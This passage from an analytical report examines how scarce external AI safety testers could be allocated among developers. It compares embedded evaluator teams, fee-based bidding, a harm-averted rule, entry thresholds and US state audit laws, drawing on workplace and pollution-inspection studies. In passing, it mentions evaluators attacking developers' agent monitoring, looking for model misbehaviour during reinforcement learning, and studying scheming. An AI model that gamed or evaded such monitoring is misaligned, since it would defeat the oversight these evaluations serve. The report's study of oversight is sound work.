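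METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work is therefore closer to consulting than to an outside check, though it will publish some of what it learns.

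Critics considered these terms much narrower than the access Altman had promised. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A tester-week at OpenAI therefore probably produces less assurance currently than a METR tester-week at Anthropic.

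The arrangements also differ greatly in size. The published numbers of people and their time on site convert roughly into tester-weeks.

| Work | People and time | Tester-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| METR attacks Anthropic's agent monitoring, published March 2026 | 1 for three weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, summer 2026 | 3 for six days on site | about 4 |
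| METR and Redwood Research attack OpenAI's agent monitoring, published October 2026 | 2 for three weeks | 6 |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6, open-ended | about 26 a month |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | 6 for four months | about 104 |

METR has roughly 25 technical staff. If it sent two people to each of its two assessments at OpenAI, in addition to the six at Anthropic, ten would be assigned to those two developers. The other 15 or so would have to maintain METR's tests, do its research and review other developers.

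Apollo's share is harder to estimate. Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Research*, a weak, machine-written source, puts the organisation at about 20 researchers, which would mean about 30 per cent of them are going to OpenAI. Not all of the others are free to test models elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) calls evaluations the scheming team's "second priority", after research into why models scheme, and another team builds a product for monitoring coding agents.

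None of the embedded teams is at a developer that outsiders have rarely examined, and there is pressure to send more people to the same developers. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with public reports at least every quarter. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell is probably right about how deeply one company needs to be examined. But if METR doubled its team at Anthropic to twelve, nearly half its technical staff would be inside a single developer. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have also signalled support for embedded evaluators, and their companies would need evaluators too.

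### Letting payment decide

One response is to let developers bid for testers' time. The argument runs as follows.

1. Fees draw people and companies into testing, so the supply grows.
2. The developers that would pay most are those that need testing most.
3. Evaluators report as honestly to a client that pays them as they would to anyone else.
4. Therefore payment directs a growing supply of honest testing to where developers need it most.

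Letting developers bid for evaluations is attractive because nobody has to estimate how dangerous each developer's models are. A developer knows its own weaknesses better than any allocator, and would use that knowledge in deciding what to bid. Fees also place the cost on the company that creates the risk instead of on donors or taxpayers.

There is some evidence for the first premise. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. But Vals builds tests of how well models perform tasks in particular industries, which is what its customers want to know. Fees draw people into the kinds of testing that customers buy, and this may do little for the search for dangerous capabilities. Fees also add testers slowly where skill is scarce, as METR's well-paid vacancies suggest. In the meantime, a higher bid mostly moves a tester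 from one developer to another.

The second premise is mistaken because a developer's need for testing is different from its willingness and ability to pay for it. A developer will pay for testing that improves its product or reputation, but it has much less reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers unless the law will make it compensate them. Two developers with equally dangerous models may make very different bids because one has more money.

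In the running example, suppose A, the large developer with strong in-house testing, buys four of the six blocks and B buys two. A's preventable harm falls from 24 to 1.5, averting 22.5 units, and B's falls from 40 to 10, averting another 30. The total is 52.5 units out of a possible 112, and C, D and E get no testing. A's fourth block averts only 1.5 units, while a first block at C would have averted 16. A might still sensibly buy the fourth block, because a more thorough report could win customers even if the testers found almost nothing new.

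Liability would bring bids closer to need. If C had to compensate everyone its open models harmed, or insure itself against such claims, it would have a strong reason to outbid A for that block. This works less well for D, the small company that works on biology, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If D's model might cause damage worth a hundred times D's assets, D has little financial reason to prevent the damage beyond what it could pay for, and an insurer might refuse to cover D at all.

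Researchers have tested the third premise directly, though in another industry. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have regular environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left the rest in the usual one. In the reformed system, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

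Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), whereas independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Auditors who worked in both systems at once were also more truthful in the reformed one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than character. The factories then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

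The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from pooled pay and how much from random assignment or repeated measurements. It would also be harder to copy in AI. A technician can measure the dust from a chimney again, but there is seldom an agreed measurement for checking an evaluator's judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its users. The experiment shows that professional auditors can become very unreliable when the company they examine both chooses and pays them, but it does not show that AI evaluators falsify anything.

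AI developers nearly always choose their evaluators, and some also pay them. OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing, and no payment depends on the results, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing agency that summarised the company's rules. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, warned in the CNBC report that evaluators who depend on the large laboratories for revenue could begin "rubber-stamping". METR avoids this pressure by taking no fees, but it still needs developers to invite it back.

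Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. This resembles the central pool in Gujarat, and Anthropic has endorsed the general idea. Companies would still pay for evaluations but would have less influence over the evaluators. But Gujarat already required an audit of every factory in the experiment, so the researchers only had to decide who audited whom. An AI fund with too few testers would also have to decide which developers go without an evaluation, and neither pooling the fees nor assigning evaluators at random would settle that.

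### The queue for medical devices

In the European Union, makers of all but the simplest medical devices generally need a certificate from a notified body before they can sell their products. Notified bodies are organisations, mostly private companies, that national authorities have approved for this work. Each maker must find a notified body of its own choosing and pay its fees. Around 2010 it emerged that the French company PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone, although the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system. The scandal helped to produce a stricter law, which the EU adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021.

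The new law reduced the supply of certification just as it raised demand. Every notified body had to seek approval again under tougher conditions, and British ones lost their status when the United Kingdom left the EU. Meanwhile, makers needed new certificates even for devices they had sold for years. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal for emergency changes. Only 36 notified bodies then had approval under the new law, and about 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. The Commission also blamed the makers, because many had prepared poorly for the change.

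MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, surveyed makers in 2022 and found that certification took 13 to 18 months on average. At least 15 per cent of small and medium-sized makers had no notified body. The association wanted looser rules and so had an interest in making the problem look severe, but small companies would probably suffer most. A company with one device may have no income until the certificate arrives, while a large maker can employ specialists to prepare its applications and rely on income from its other products while it waits.

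Fees eventually attracted more certifiers, and about 50 notified bodies had approval by 2025. But approval took years, and the bodies had to find and train qualified staff, so capacity grew too slowly for the original deadlines. In March 2023 the EU extended them to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, provided that makers applied by May 2024. The extension kept useful products in hospitals, but patients also went on receiving devices that no notified body had yet checked against the stricter rules.

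Illinois could face a similar choice in 2028, when its annual audits of large AI developers begin. It will have far fewer companies to audit than the EU had devices to certify, but each audit will be broader and few people can do the work. If the auditors cannot keep up, the state will have to delay enforcement, accept less thorough audits or penalise companies that could not find an auditor.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a larger reform of the device rules. Certificates would no longer expire automatically after five years, and notified bodies would instead review devices at intervals based on risk. Small makers would pay lower fees, which would help them afford certification, but only the less frequent reviews would free notified bodies' time for the companies still in the queue.

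## Testing where it averts the most harm

An allocator with the power to send testers anywhere could ignore invitations and fees, and give each block of testing to the developer where it averts the most expected harm. To find a model's expected harm, the allocator multiplies the size of each harm the model might cause by its probability and adds the results. A unit of harm counts the same whoever suffers it, with no extra weight for people who are worse off.

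The argument for this rule is that testing is meant to protect people. If a tester-week at B would prevent twice as much harm as one at A, sending it to A leaves people to suffer harm that the same work could have prevented. Sending it to A might still be right if A were owed the time, but developers are mostly owed only impartial treatment. The rule is impartial because it applies the same standard to every developer, whatever its size or wealth.

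### Comparing the last block everywhere

If the last block at one developer averts less harm than an extra block would avert at another, the allocator can avert more harm in total by moving it. In the best division, then, the last block at every tested developer averts at least as much harm as one more block would avert at any other developer. If the allocator can move single hours instead of whole blocks, the last hour in the best division averts about the same amount of harm at every developer that gets any testing.

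In the running example, each block at a developer averts half as much harm as the block before it. When returns diminish like this, the allocator can find the best division by assigning one block at a time to the developer where it would avert the most harm.

| Developer | First block averts | Second block averts | Third block averts | Blocks received | Preventable harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
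| A | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 7 |
| E | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |

B gets the first block, which averts 20 units of harm. C gets the next (16), then A (12). A second block at B then averts 10, and a second at C averts 8. The sixth and last block goes to D, where it averts 7 units, compared with 6 at A, 5 at B, 4 at C and 1 at E. The six blocks avert 73 of the 112 units. When A and B bought all the testing, the same number of tester-weeks averted 52.5.

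The last blocks avert unequal amounts, from 7 to 12 units, because each block is large. If the allocator could divide the 24 tester-weeks freely, A would get about 5.6 weeks, B 8.6, C 7.3 and D 2.5. Each of the four would then have about 9 units of preventable harm left, and the total averted would rise only slightly, to 73.8. E would still get nothing, since it starts with only 2 units.

The four developers have equal harm left only because the example assumes that testing removes the same proportion of harm at each one. A developer that starts with H units of harm has H/2ˣ units left after x blocks of testing. Each hour removes a fixed fraction of what remains, so developers with equal gains from the last hour have equal harm left. If poor access slowed testers at B, testing there would stop under the rule while more harm remained than at the other developers.

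Allocating one block at a time can also fail when testing averts harm only after a long start. An evaluation team may spend its first month at a company learning how the internal systems work and find nothing until the second. If one block at a developer averted nothing and two averted 30 units, an allocator who looked only one block ahead would never test there, even though those two blocks would avert twice as much harm as the last two in the example. In these cases, the allocator has to compare whole assignments instead of single blocks.

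### Danger and what testing can change

The developer with the most dangerous models need not get the most testing. Suppose A's models carried another 200 units of expected harm that known tests could not detect or known fixes could not remove. A would then be by far the most dangerous of the five, but it would still get one block, because testing would not reduce the extra harm. That harm might still be a good reason to delay A's release.

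What a developer does with the findings matters just as much. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed, so outside tests sometimes change what reaches the public. Suppose B fixed only a quarter of what testers found. Its models would be as dangerous as before, but its preventable harm would fall from 40 units to 10. B would then get one block instead of two, A would get two, and the total harm averted would be 54.

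This result is awkward because B could get rid of testers by ignoring them. The calculation is still right if testing reduces harm only through the developer's own repairs. But if testers can publish their findings, customers may leave B or a government may intervene, and the estimate should include those effects. An allocator should therefore check whether anyone else would act on the findings before ruling out a developer that ignores them.

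The number of faults found is also a poor guide. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) says the US tax authority gives great weight to how easily it can prove wrongdoing, and so audits many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit. Auditing ten very rich people might find nothing in nine cases but recover $500,000 in the tenth. An evaluator judged by how many faults it finds would be similarly tempted to test E's ordinary chatbot, which may have many faults that hurt hardly anyone.

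### Benefits that reach other developers

A block of testing can help more than the developer that receives it. It can teach evaluators a new method, reveal a fault that other models share, or improve a model that other companies have built products on. The simple rule undervalues such testing because it leaves out these wider benefits.

Evaluators apparently already take some of this into account. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at METR and Apollo Research, wrote in January 2026 that assessors choose among assessments by factors like the system's expected risk and what they would learn from the work, for example by trying a kind of access or analysis that nobody has used before. They were describing a practice they know well rather than reporting a measurement. Their account is also consistent with testing being concentrated at OpenAI and Anthropic, because evaluators who want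 non-public access can choose only among the developers that offer it.

What evaluators learn could justify some of that concentration. They can later use methods developed on the most advanced systems to test less capable models that present the same dangers, and auditors who work with several companies can pass on safeguards from the more experienced companies to the less experienced ones. But evaluators probably learn less from a tenth assessment at a familiar company than from a first at an unfamiliar one, so this justification should weaken as they repeat the same work.

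Testing a base model can protect everyone who uses a product built on it. Brundage and colleagues call such "upstream" improvements highly leveraged, and add that an audit of a company building on a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model itself. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can repair it for every customer at once, but companies that have downloaded an open model keep the old version until they choose to replace it.

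Suppose D built its biology tool on C's open model, and the first block at C also removes 4 of D's 14 units of preventable harm. That block now averts 20 units instead of 16. D has 10 units left, so a block of its own would avert only 5, and the sixth block goes to A, where it averts 6. The total averted rises from 73 to 76, but D's users are left with 10 units of preventable harm instead of 7 because D no longer gets its own test. An allocator who counts spillovers will often favour large developers of base models, and should check that small companies actually receive the benefit.

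American workplaces provide good evidence on spillovers from inspections. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, used the fact that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had chosen some of its inspections at random. One extra inspection reduced the rate of injuries serious enough to keep people off work at the same firm's other sites by 2.2 per cent over the next four years, and by 7.7 per cent at those in the same region. They detected no effect at other firms in the same area and industry.

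If AI companies behave similarly, testing one model will make the developer's other models somewhat safer, but competitors will learn little unless someone tells them. Publishing the findings may extend the benefit to competitors. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which OSHA's press releases about penalties improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry. An allocator should therefore give more credit for spillovers to an evaluator that can publish or share its findings than to one bound by a confidential contract.

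### Evidence from workplace and pollution inspectors

Public inspectors have had to choose their targets for much longer than AI evaluators. OSHA and its state partners can visit fewer than 1 per cent of the workplaces they oversee each year. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that ranked workplaces in hazardous industries by the injury rates they had reported for two years earlier. The 3,500 or so workplaces with the highest rates went on a primary list, and about 7,000 more with the next highest rates went on a secondary list. When a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software picked workplaces from the list at random.

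Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared workplaces that were picked in this draw between 2001 and 2010 with those that were not. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. They used half of the randomised workplaces to train two statistical models. One predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and the other estimated how many an inspection would prevent. They used the remaining workplaces to estimate how well OSHA would have done by following each model's ranking.

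With the same number of inspections, OSHA would have averted 2.2 times as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where the estimated effect was largest, according to a passage from the study quoted by Conversable Economist. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have averted 2.1 times as many, and inspecting those with the most injuries over the previous four years, 1.9 times as many. The researchers explain in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) that a workplace with a bad record may no longer be dangerous, and that the most dangerous workplaces are not always those that an inspection improves most.

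These results support the harm-averted rule, but the simplest method achieved most of the gain. Injuries in a single year vary a lot by chance, so four years of injuries are a more reliable sign of a lasting problem. Part of the gain probably also came from counting injuries instead of injuries per worker, which directs inspectors to large workplaces where more people can benefit. The rule strictly requires predicting the effect of a visit, but doing so added little beyond predicting the number of injuries.

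The size of the average effect is less certain than the published figure suggests. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the researchers' pre-specified analysis found a reduction of only 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. This fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The estimate is conservative, because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the comparison workplaces and the analysis did not adjust for this. Inspections probably do prevent injuries, but each one could prevent well under 2.4.

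In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL. The researchers doubled the rate of inspection for some of the plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random rather than target them. The regulator cited these plants for violations more than twice as often as the others, but they complied only slightly better.

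The regulator normally used its own judgement to choose which plants to inspect. Half of them received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues modelled how plants and the regulator respond to each other and estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This ratio comes from simulations, so it depends on the model being roughly right. They found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so even a poorly informed official can apparently do much better than chance. They also found that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

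In both cases, where inspectors went mattered about as much as how many visits they made. That is encouraging for AI, where adding testers is slow. But the numbers do not apply to AI. OSHA had years of injury records from tens of thousands of workplaces, and a new AI model has none. Its predecessor's record may be misleading, because the new model may be able to do things the old one could not. There are also too few AI developers for anyone to learn from random draws which of them respond best to testing.

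Records can mislead even where they exist. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) notes that targeting by injury rate sent OSHA to many firms that complied fully, and missed others that reported inaccurately or whose hazards had not yet caused grave harm. Most of the worst dangers of AI have not yet caused grave harm either. A biology model that could help someone make a pathogen will have a clean record until someone uses it to make one. According to the article, other warning signs, such as financial turmoil or a habit of flouting unrelated rules, would probably predict dangerous workplaces better. Those allocating AI evaluations could likewise consider whether a developer has kept its earlier safety promises, though nobody has shown how well this predicts the harm its models will do.

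OSHA can also inspect unannounced and issue fines, powers that most AI evaluators lack. An AI evaluator usually needs the developer's permission for anything beyond customer access, so even a perfect ranking of developers would be of limited use without a way to obtain deeper access.

### Estimating harm before the test

The most obvious difficulty with this rule is estimating how much harm a test would avert before anyone has run it. But the estimates only need to be good enough to compare developers, and a developer's own published tests and the purpose of its product give some guidance.

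Confusing two developers that both have a good deal of preventable harm does little damage, because both still get tested. If the allocator confused A with B, it would give A two blocks and B one, and would avert 69 units of harm instead of 73. Overlooking a dangerous developer is much worse. If D's preventable harm were 140 units but the allocator believed it was 2, A, B and C would get two blocks each, which would avert 72 units. With the correct figure, D would get three blocks and the others one each, which would avert 170.5 units.

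This kind of mistake is likely to fall on the developers the allocator knows least about. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) analyses what happens when an allocator can predict risk more accurately in one group than in another. Risk estimates for the well-documented group vary widely, and some are very high. In the other group, the allocator cannot tell dangerous members from harmless ones, so everyone gets an estimate near the average. If there are only enough resources to cover the few highest estimates, almost all of those resources can go to the well-documented group, even when the other group contains just as much risk.

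Large AI developers publish long reports about their models and have been through outside tests before, so an allocator can recognise when one of them is unusually dangerous. By contrast, twenty small biology companies might all look moderately risky and narrowly miss selection, even though one of them is more dangerous than any large developer. Forcing the allocation to compensate can also waste much of the resource. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that some common fairness requirements send nearly all of a resource to a group the allocator knows almost nothing about, where most of it achieves little.

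The allocator does better by counting what a test reveals about where to test next. Suppose D's 14 units are the average of a 10 per cent chance that its model is dangerous, with 140 units of preventable harm, and a 90 per cent chance that it is harmless. One block is enough to tell which. If the allocator tests D last, the expected total is 73 as before. If it tests D first and finds danger, it can send D two more blocks and avert 170.5 units in all. If it finds nothing, it can spend the other five blocks on A, B and C and avert 66. Testing D first therefore raises the expected total to about 76.5.

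The same block at D is more valuable only because it came early enough to change later decisions. An allocator following the harm-averted rule should therefore run some early tests on developers whose risk is uncertain, even when that risk looks modest on average. Long embedded assignments make it harder to act on the results, because a team that has promised one company four months cannot easily move when another company's model turns out to be worse.

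### Developers that expect no test

The rule could also lead developers to do less testing of their own. E, which the rule leaves out, can predict that no outside tester will come and might then neglect its own testing. B gets two blocks partly because its in-house testing is weaker than A's, so it may be able to dismiss some of its own testers and let outsiders do their work for free. Charging B for the outside work, through a common fund that B does not control, would remove most of the saving.

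Random inspections are the usual remedy for carelessness among those who don't expect to be inspected. A 1993 California law required the state's safety agency to choose some of its inspections at random to improve compliance, according to ISHN's *Study*. In the running example, the allocator could assign five blocks by the rule and choose the developer for the sixth at random from all five. The sixth block would then avert 4.6 units of harm on average instead of 7, which is 2.4 fewer. The random choice is worthwhile if the chance of being tested leads the five developers together to remove more than 2.4 units of harm that they would otherwise have left.

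The evidence that such a threat works is mixed. Johnson and colleagues compared American workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's primary inspection list. Those just above it were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next. Among those that OSHA happened not to inspect, injuries were no lower than among workplaces just below the cut-off. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list and the cut-off changed nearly every year, so many managers probably didn't know that their risk of inspection had risen. AI developers would know when their risk had risen, because there are few of them and the allocator would publish its rule.

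The Gujarat study suggests another reason why random inspections may not deter violations. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that regulation imposed most of its costs on extreme polluters, and that an average random inspection cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one. A plant that was over the limit but not an extreme polluter had little to fear from an extra visit. Similarly, E would have little reason to prepare for a random AI test unless the test had consequences, such as a published report or a delayed release.

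There is also a theoretical argument that uncertainty improves developers' behaviour, though it concerns which tasks evaluators choose rather than which developers they test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) models a developer that wants a high score from an evaluator whose tests cover only some of the abilities that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes its tests, the developer has no reason to improve at anything else. If the evaluator draws a task at random from a private set, the developer does best by improving at everything it thinks might come up, including abilities the evaluator has no test for. This advantage fades as the developer sees more results and learns what the evaluator tends to test, unless the evaluator keeps adding new kinds of tasks.

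A developer's uncertainty about whether testers will come may have much the same effect, and should fade less, because last year's draw doesn't help predict this year's. Brundage and colleagues give another reason to test beyond the usual companies. When only some developers take part in audits, the careful ones bear the burden and the public remains exposed to the weakest. Until someone measures whether a random draw keeps every developer alert, reserving perhaps one block in six for it seems reasonable.

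### Rare catastrophes

Expected harm can also become unmanageable when one possible harm is enormous. Suppose testing at A has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe of two billion units. That adds 2,000 units to A's preventable harm, and all six blocks go to A, because even the sixth averts about 32 units, more than the first would avert at B. If the chance is instead one in a billion, the catastrophe adds only 2 units, and the allocation is the same as without the catastrophe.

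Nobody can tell whether an event that has never happened has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, so the whole allocation would depend on a guess. Anyone who wanted more testing for a particular developer or danger would only need to argue for a slightly higher probability. Outside testers would do nothing to protect people from ordinary failures, such as fraud or bad medical advice.

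Leaving catastrophes out would be no better, since preventing them is a large part of why outside testing exists. The allocator can instead estimate how much testing reduces the chance of catastrophe, and ask evaluators to explain what they might find and who would act on it. Many alarming scenarios add little to the estimate once evaluators have to describe the test that would prevent them. If A, B and C have similarly capable models, much the same catastrophe may be possible at each of them. A large estimate then raises all three figures, so it affects the choice between them much less than if it applied to A alone.

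It also helps to work out the allocation under several estimates of the chance. A's first block is justified whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion, so the allocator can commit it without deciding which estimate is right. A's fifth and sixth blocks are justified only if the chance is one in a million, so anyone who wants them should have to support that figure with evidence about the model.

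Testers' skills also limit how much a single estimate can shift the allocation. The example treats all tester-weeks as interchangeable, but testers specialise, so an allocator can compare developers separately for each kind of expertise. Given a frightening estimate about engineered diseases, the allocator would then send all the biologists to one company, while the other testers continued working elsewhere. This method doesn't determine how many biologists to train, and the guess about catastrophe would still strongly influence that decision.

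## Entry thresholds for mandatory testing

Under an entry threshold, every developer above a set level of some measure, such as revenue, must undergo external testing, while developers at or below that level are exempt. Legislators have mostly used these thresholds instead of estimating how much harm a test would avert, which is harder to measure.

A sufficiency standard sets how much testing is enough. In Britain, most cars need an annual inspection once they are three years old. The age rule is an entry threshold, while the list of parts the mechanic must check works more like a sufficiency standard. A law can have one without the other. Illinois, for example, specifies which AI developers need an annual audit but sets no minimum amount of work for the auditor.

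The usual argument for thresholds is that they are predictable, easy to apply and hard to lobby against case by case. A developer can tell in advance whether it must be tested, so it can budget for a test and find a tester. An official needs only one figure for each developer instead of an estimate of harm, and cannot quietly excuse one company while holding its rivals to the published threshold. If the figure rises and falls with danger, and there are enough testers for every developer above the threshold, testers go roughly where they are needed, with little room for favouritism.

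### What a line can measure

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs state officials reviewing its definitions to consider three aims: developers should ideally know before training a model whether the law will cover them, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check it. The available measures differ a good deal in how well they meet each aim.

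| Measure | What it tracks | What it misses | Cost of applying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Size of the training run and, roughly, general ability | Small specialised models, efficient training, safeguards | Low for the developer, but outsiders have to estimate it |
| Revenue | Ability to pay and, roughly, number of customers | Danger, and rich companies that sell little | Very low, because accounts already exist |
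| Capability | What the model can do | Abilities nobody tests, safeguards, number of users | High, because someone must first test the model |
| Distance from the frontier | How the model compares with the best | Older models that are still dangerous | High, and it recurs whenever a better model appears |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The American state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They do not mention the compute that another model uses to produce training data. A developer could train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, acquire much of the larger model's ability, and stay well below the threshold.

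A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date in two ways. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so dangerous models start to fall below the threshold. As chips become cheaper, more developers cross it with models that are unremarkable by then.

Revenue is easy to check, and a company above the revenue threshold can afford an audit, but revenue has little to do with danger. The state laws count affiliates' revenue, so a conglomerate cannot get under the threshold by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing still falls below the threshold, regardless of what it has built.

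Of these measures, capability is the most closely related to danger. But evaluators have to use some of their time measuring it before they know which models need further testing. Developers can also influence the result, for instance by giving testers too few days to draw out a model's full ability.

Brundage and colleagues base their threshold on distance from the frontier. They limit audits to systems within a year of the best and recommend a higher assurance level for the companies closest to the frontier. This threshold never needs updating because it moves as the best systems improve. But a developer cannot know in advance whether it will be covered, because that depends on its competitors. The threshold can also stop covering a model that could help someone design a pathogen once rivals release better ones, even though the model is no safer than before.

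### Where the lines fall among the five developers

Suppose the allocator in the running example may test only developers above a threshold, and divides the six blocks among them to avert as much harm as possible. A revenue threshold admits the two large developers, A and B. Each gets three blocks, which avert 21 units of harm at A and 35 at B. A general capability threshold also admits C, the mid-sized developer of open models. A, B and C then get two blocks each, which avert 18, 30 and 24 units.

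| Line | Developers admitted | Harm averted | Preventable harm at developers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | A, B | 56 | 48 |
| General capability | A, B, C | 72 | 16 |
| General capability or skill in biology | A, B, C, D | 73 | 2 |

The revenue threshold does badly because it excludes C, which has more preventable harm than A. The capability threshold comes within one unit of the best possible division. Both exclude D, the small biology company, but this makes little difference to the total when D has 14 units of preventable harm. The sixth block then averts 6 units at A instead of the 7 it would avert at D.

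Omitting D would allow 140 units of preventable harm if D turned out to have the dangerous model considered earlier. The danger would not change D's position relative to either line, because D would be no larger and no better at general tasks. A separate line for skill in biology would catch D if crossing any one line were enough to require testing. Legislators would have to anticipate each such danger, and specialists would have to measure it.

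Measuring capability takes testers' time. If screening all five developers took one tester-week each and averted no harm itself, 19 of the 24 weeks would remain. Dividing those weeks freely among A, B and C would avert about 65 units of harm. The capability threshold would still avert more harm than the revenue threshold, but the gap would shrink from 16 units to about 9. With fifty small developers to screen instead of three, screening would use all the available weeks and leave none for the full tests.

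### The state laws

Illinois has the only American law that requires large AI developers to hire outside auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer needs an audit only if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

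From January 1, 2028, such a developer must retain an independent third-party auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may insist that auditors read sensitive documents on its premises and take no copies.

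The audit is mainly a check on compliance. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially met the Act's requirements, which include following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An auditor could probably complete the audit without running any new tests on a model. But the work would still take up scarce people, because the auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

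The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. Two testers on METR's top advertised salary would cost slightly more than $1 million a year. The fine alone therefore gives a company little reason to buy a thorough audit, although openly defying the law could damage its reputation.

California's 2025 law, SB 53, uses the same two thresholds but does not require an audit. A large developer must publish its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. A developer that used none could apparently comply by disclosing that.

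In September 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors. The first gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). It explicitly allows developers not to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The second law creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone not on it from selling or conducting the audits the law covers (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026).

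California is therefore regulating auditors before requiring any developer to use them. This should make a mandate easier to introduce later, because companies would know whom they could hire. But if registration is demanding, it could shrink the supply of auditors at first, much as stricter approval rules did for Europe's medical-device certifiers.

New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but legislators removed the provision before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a later amendment that defined large developers by California's revenue threshold instead of computing power and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to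 $1 million. The amending bill, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), still requires developers to describe any use of third parties.

### The federal order and the pending bills

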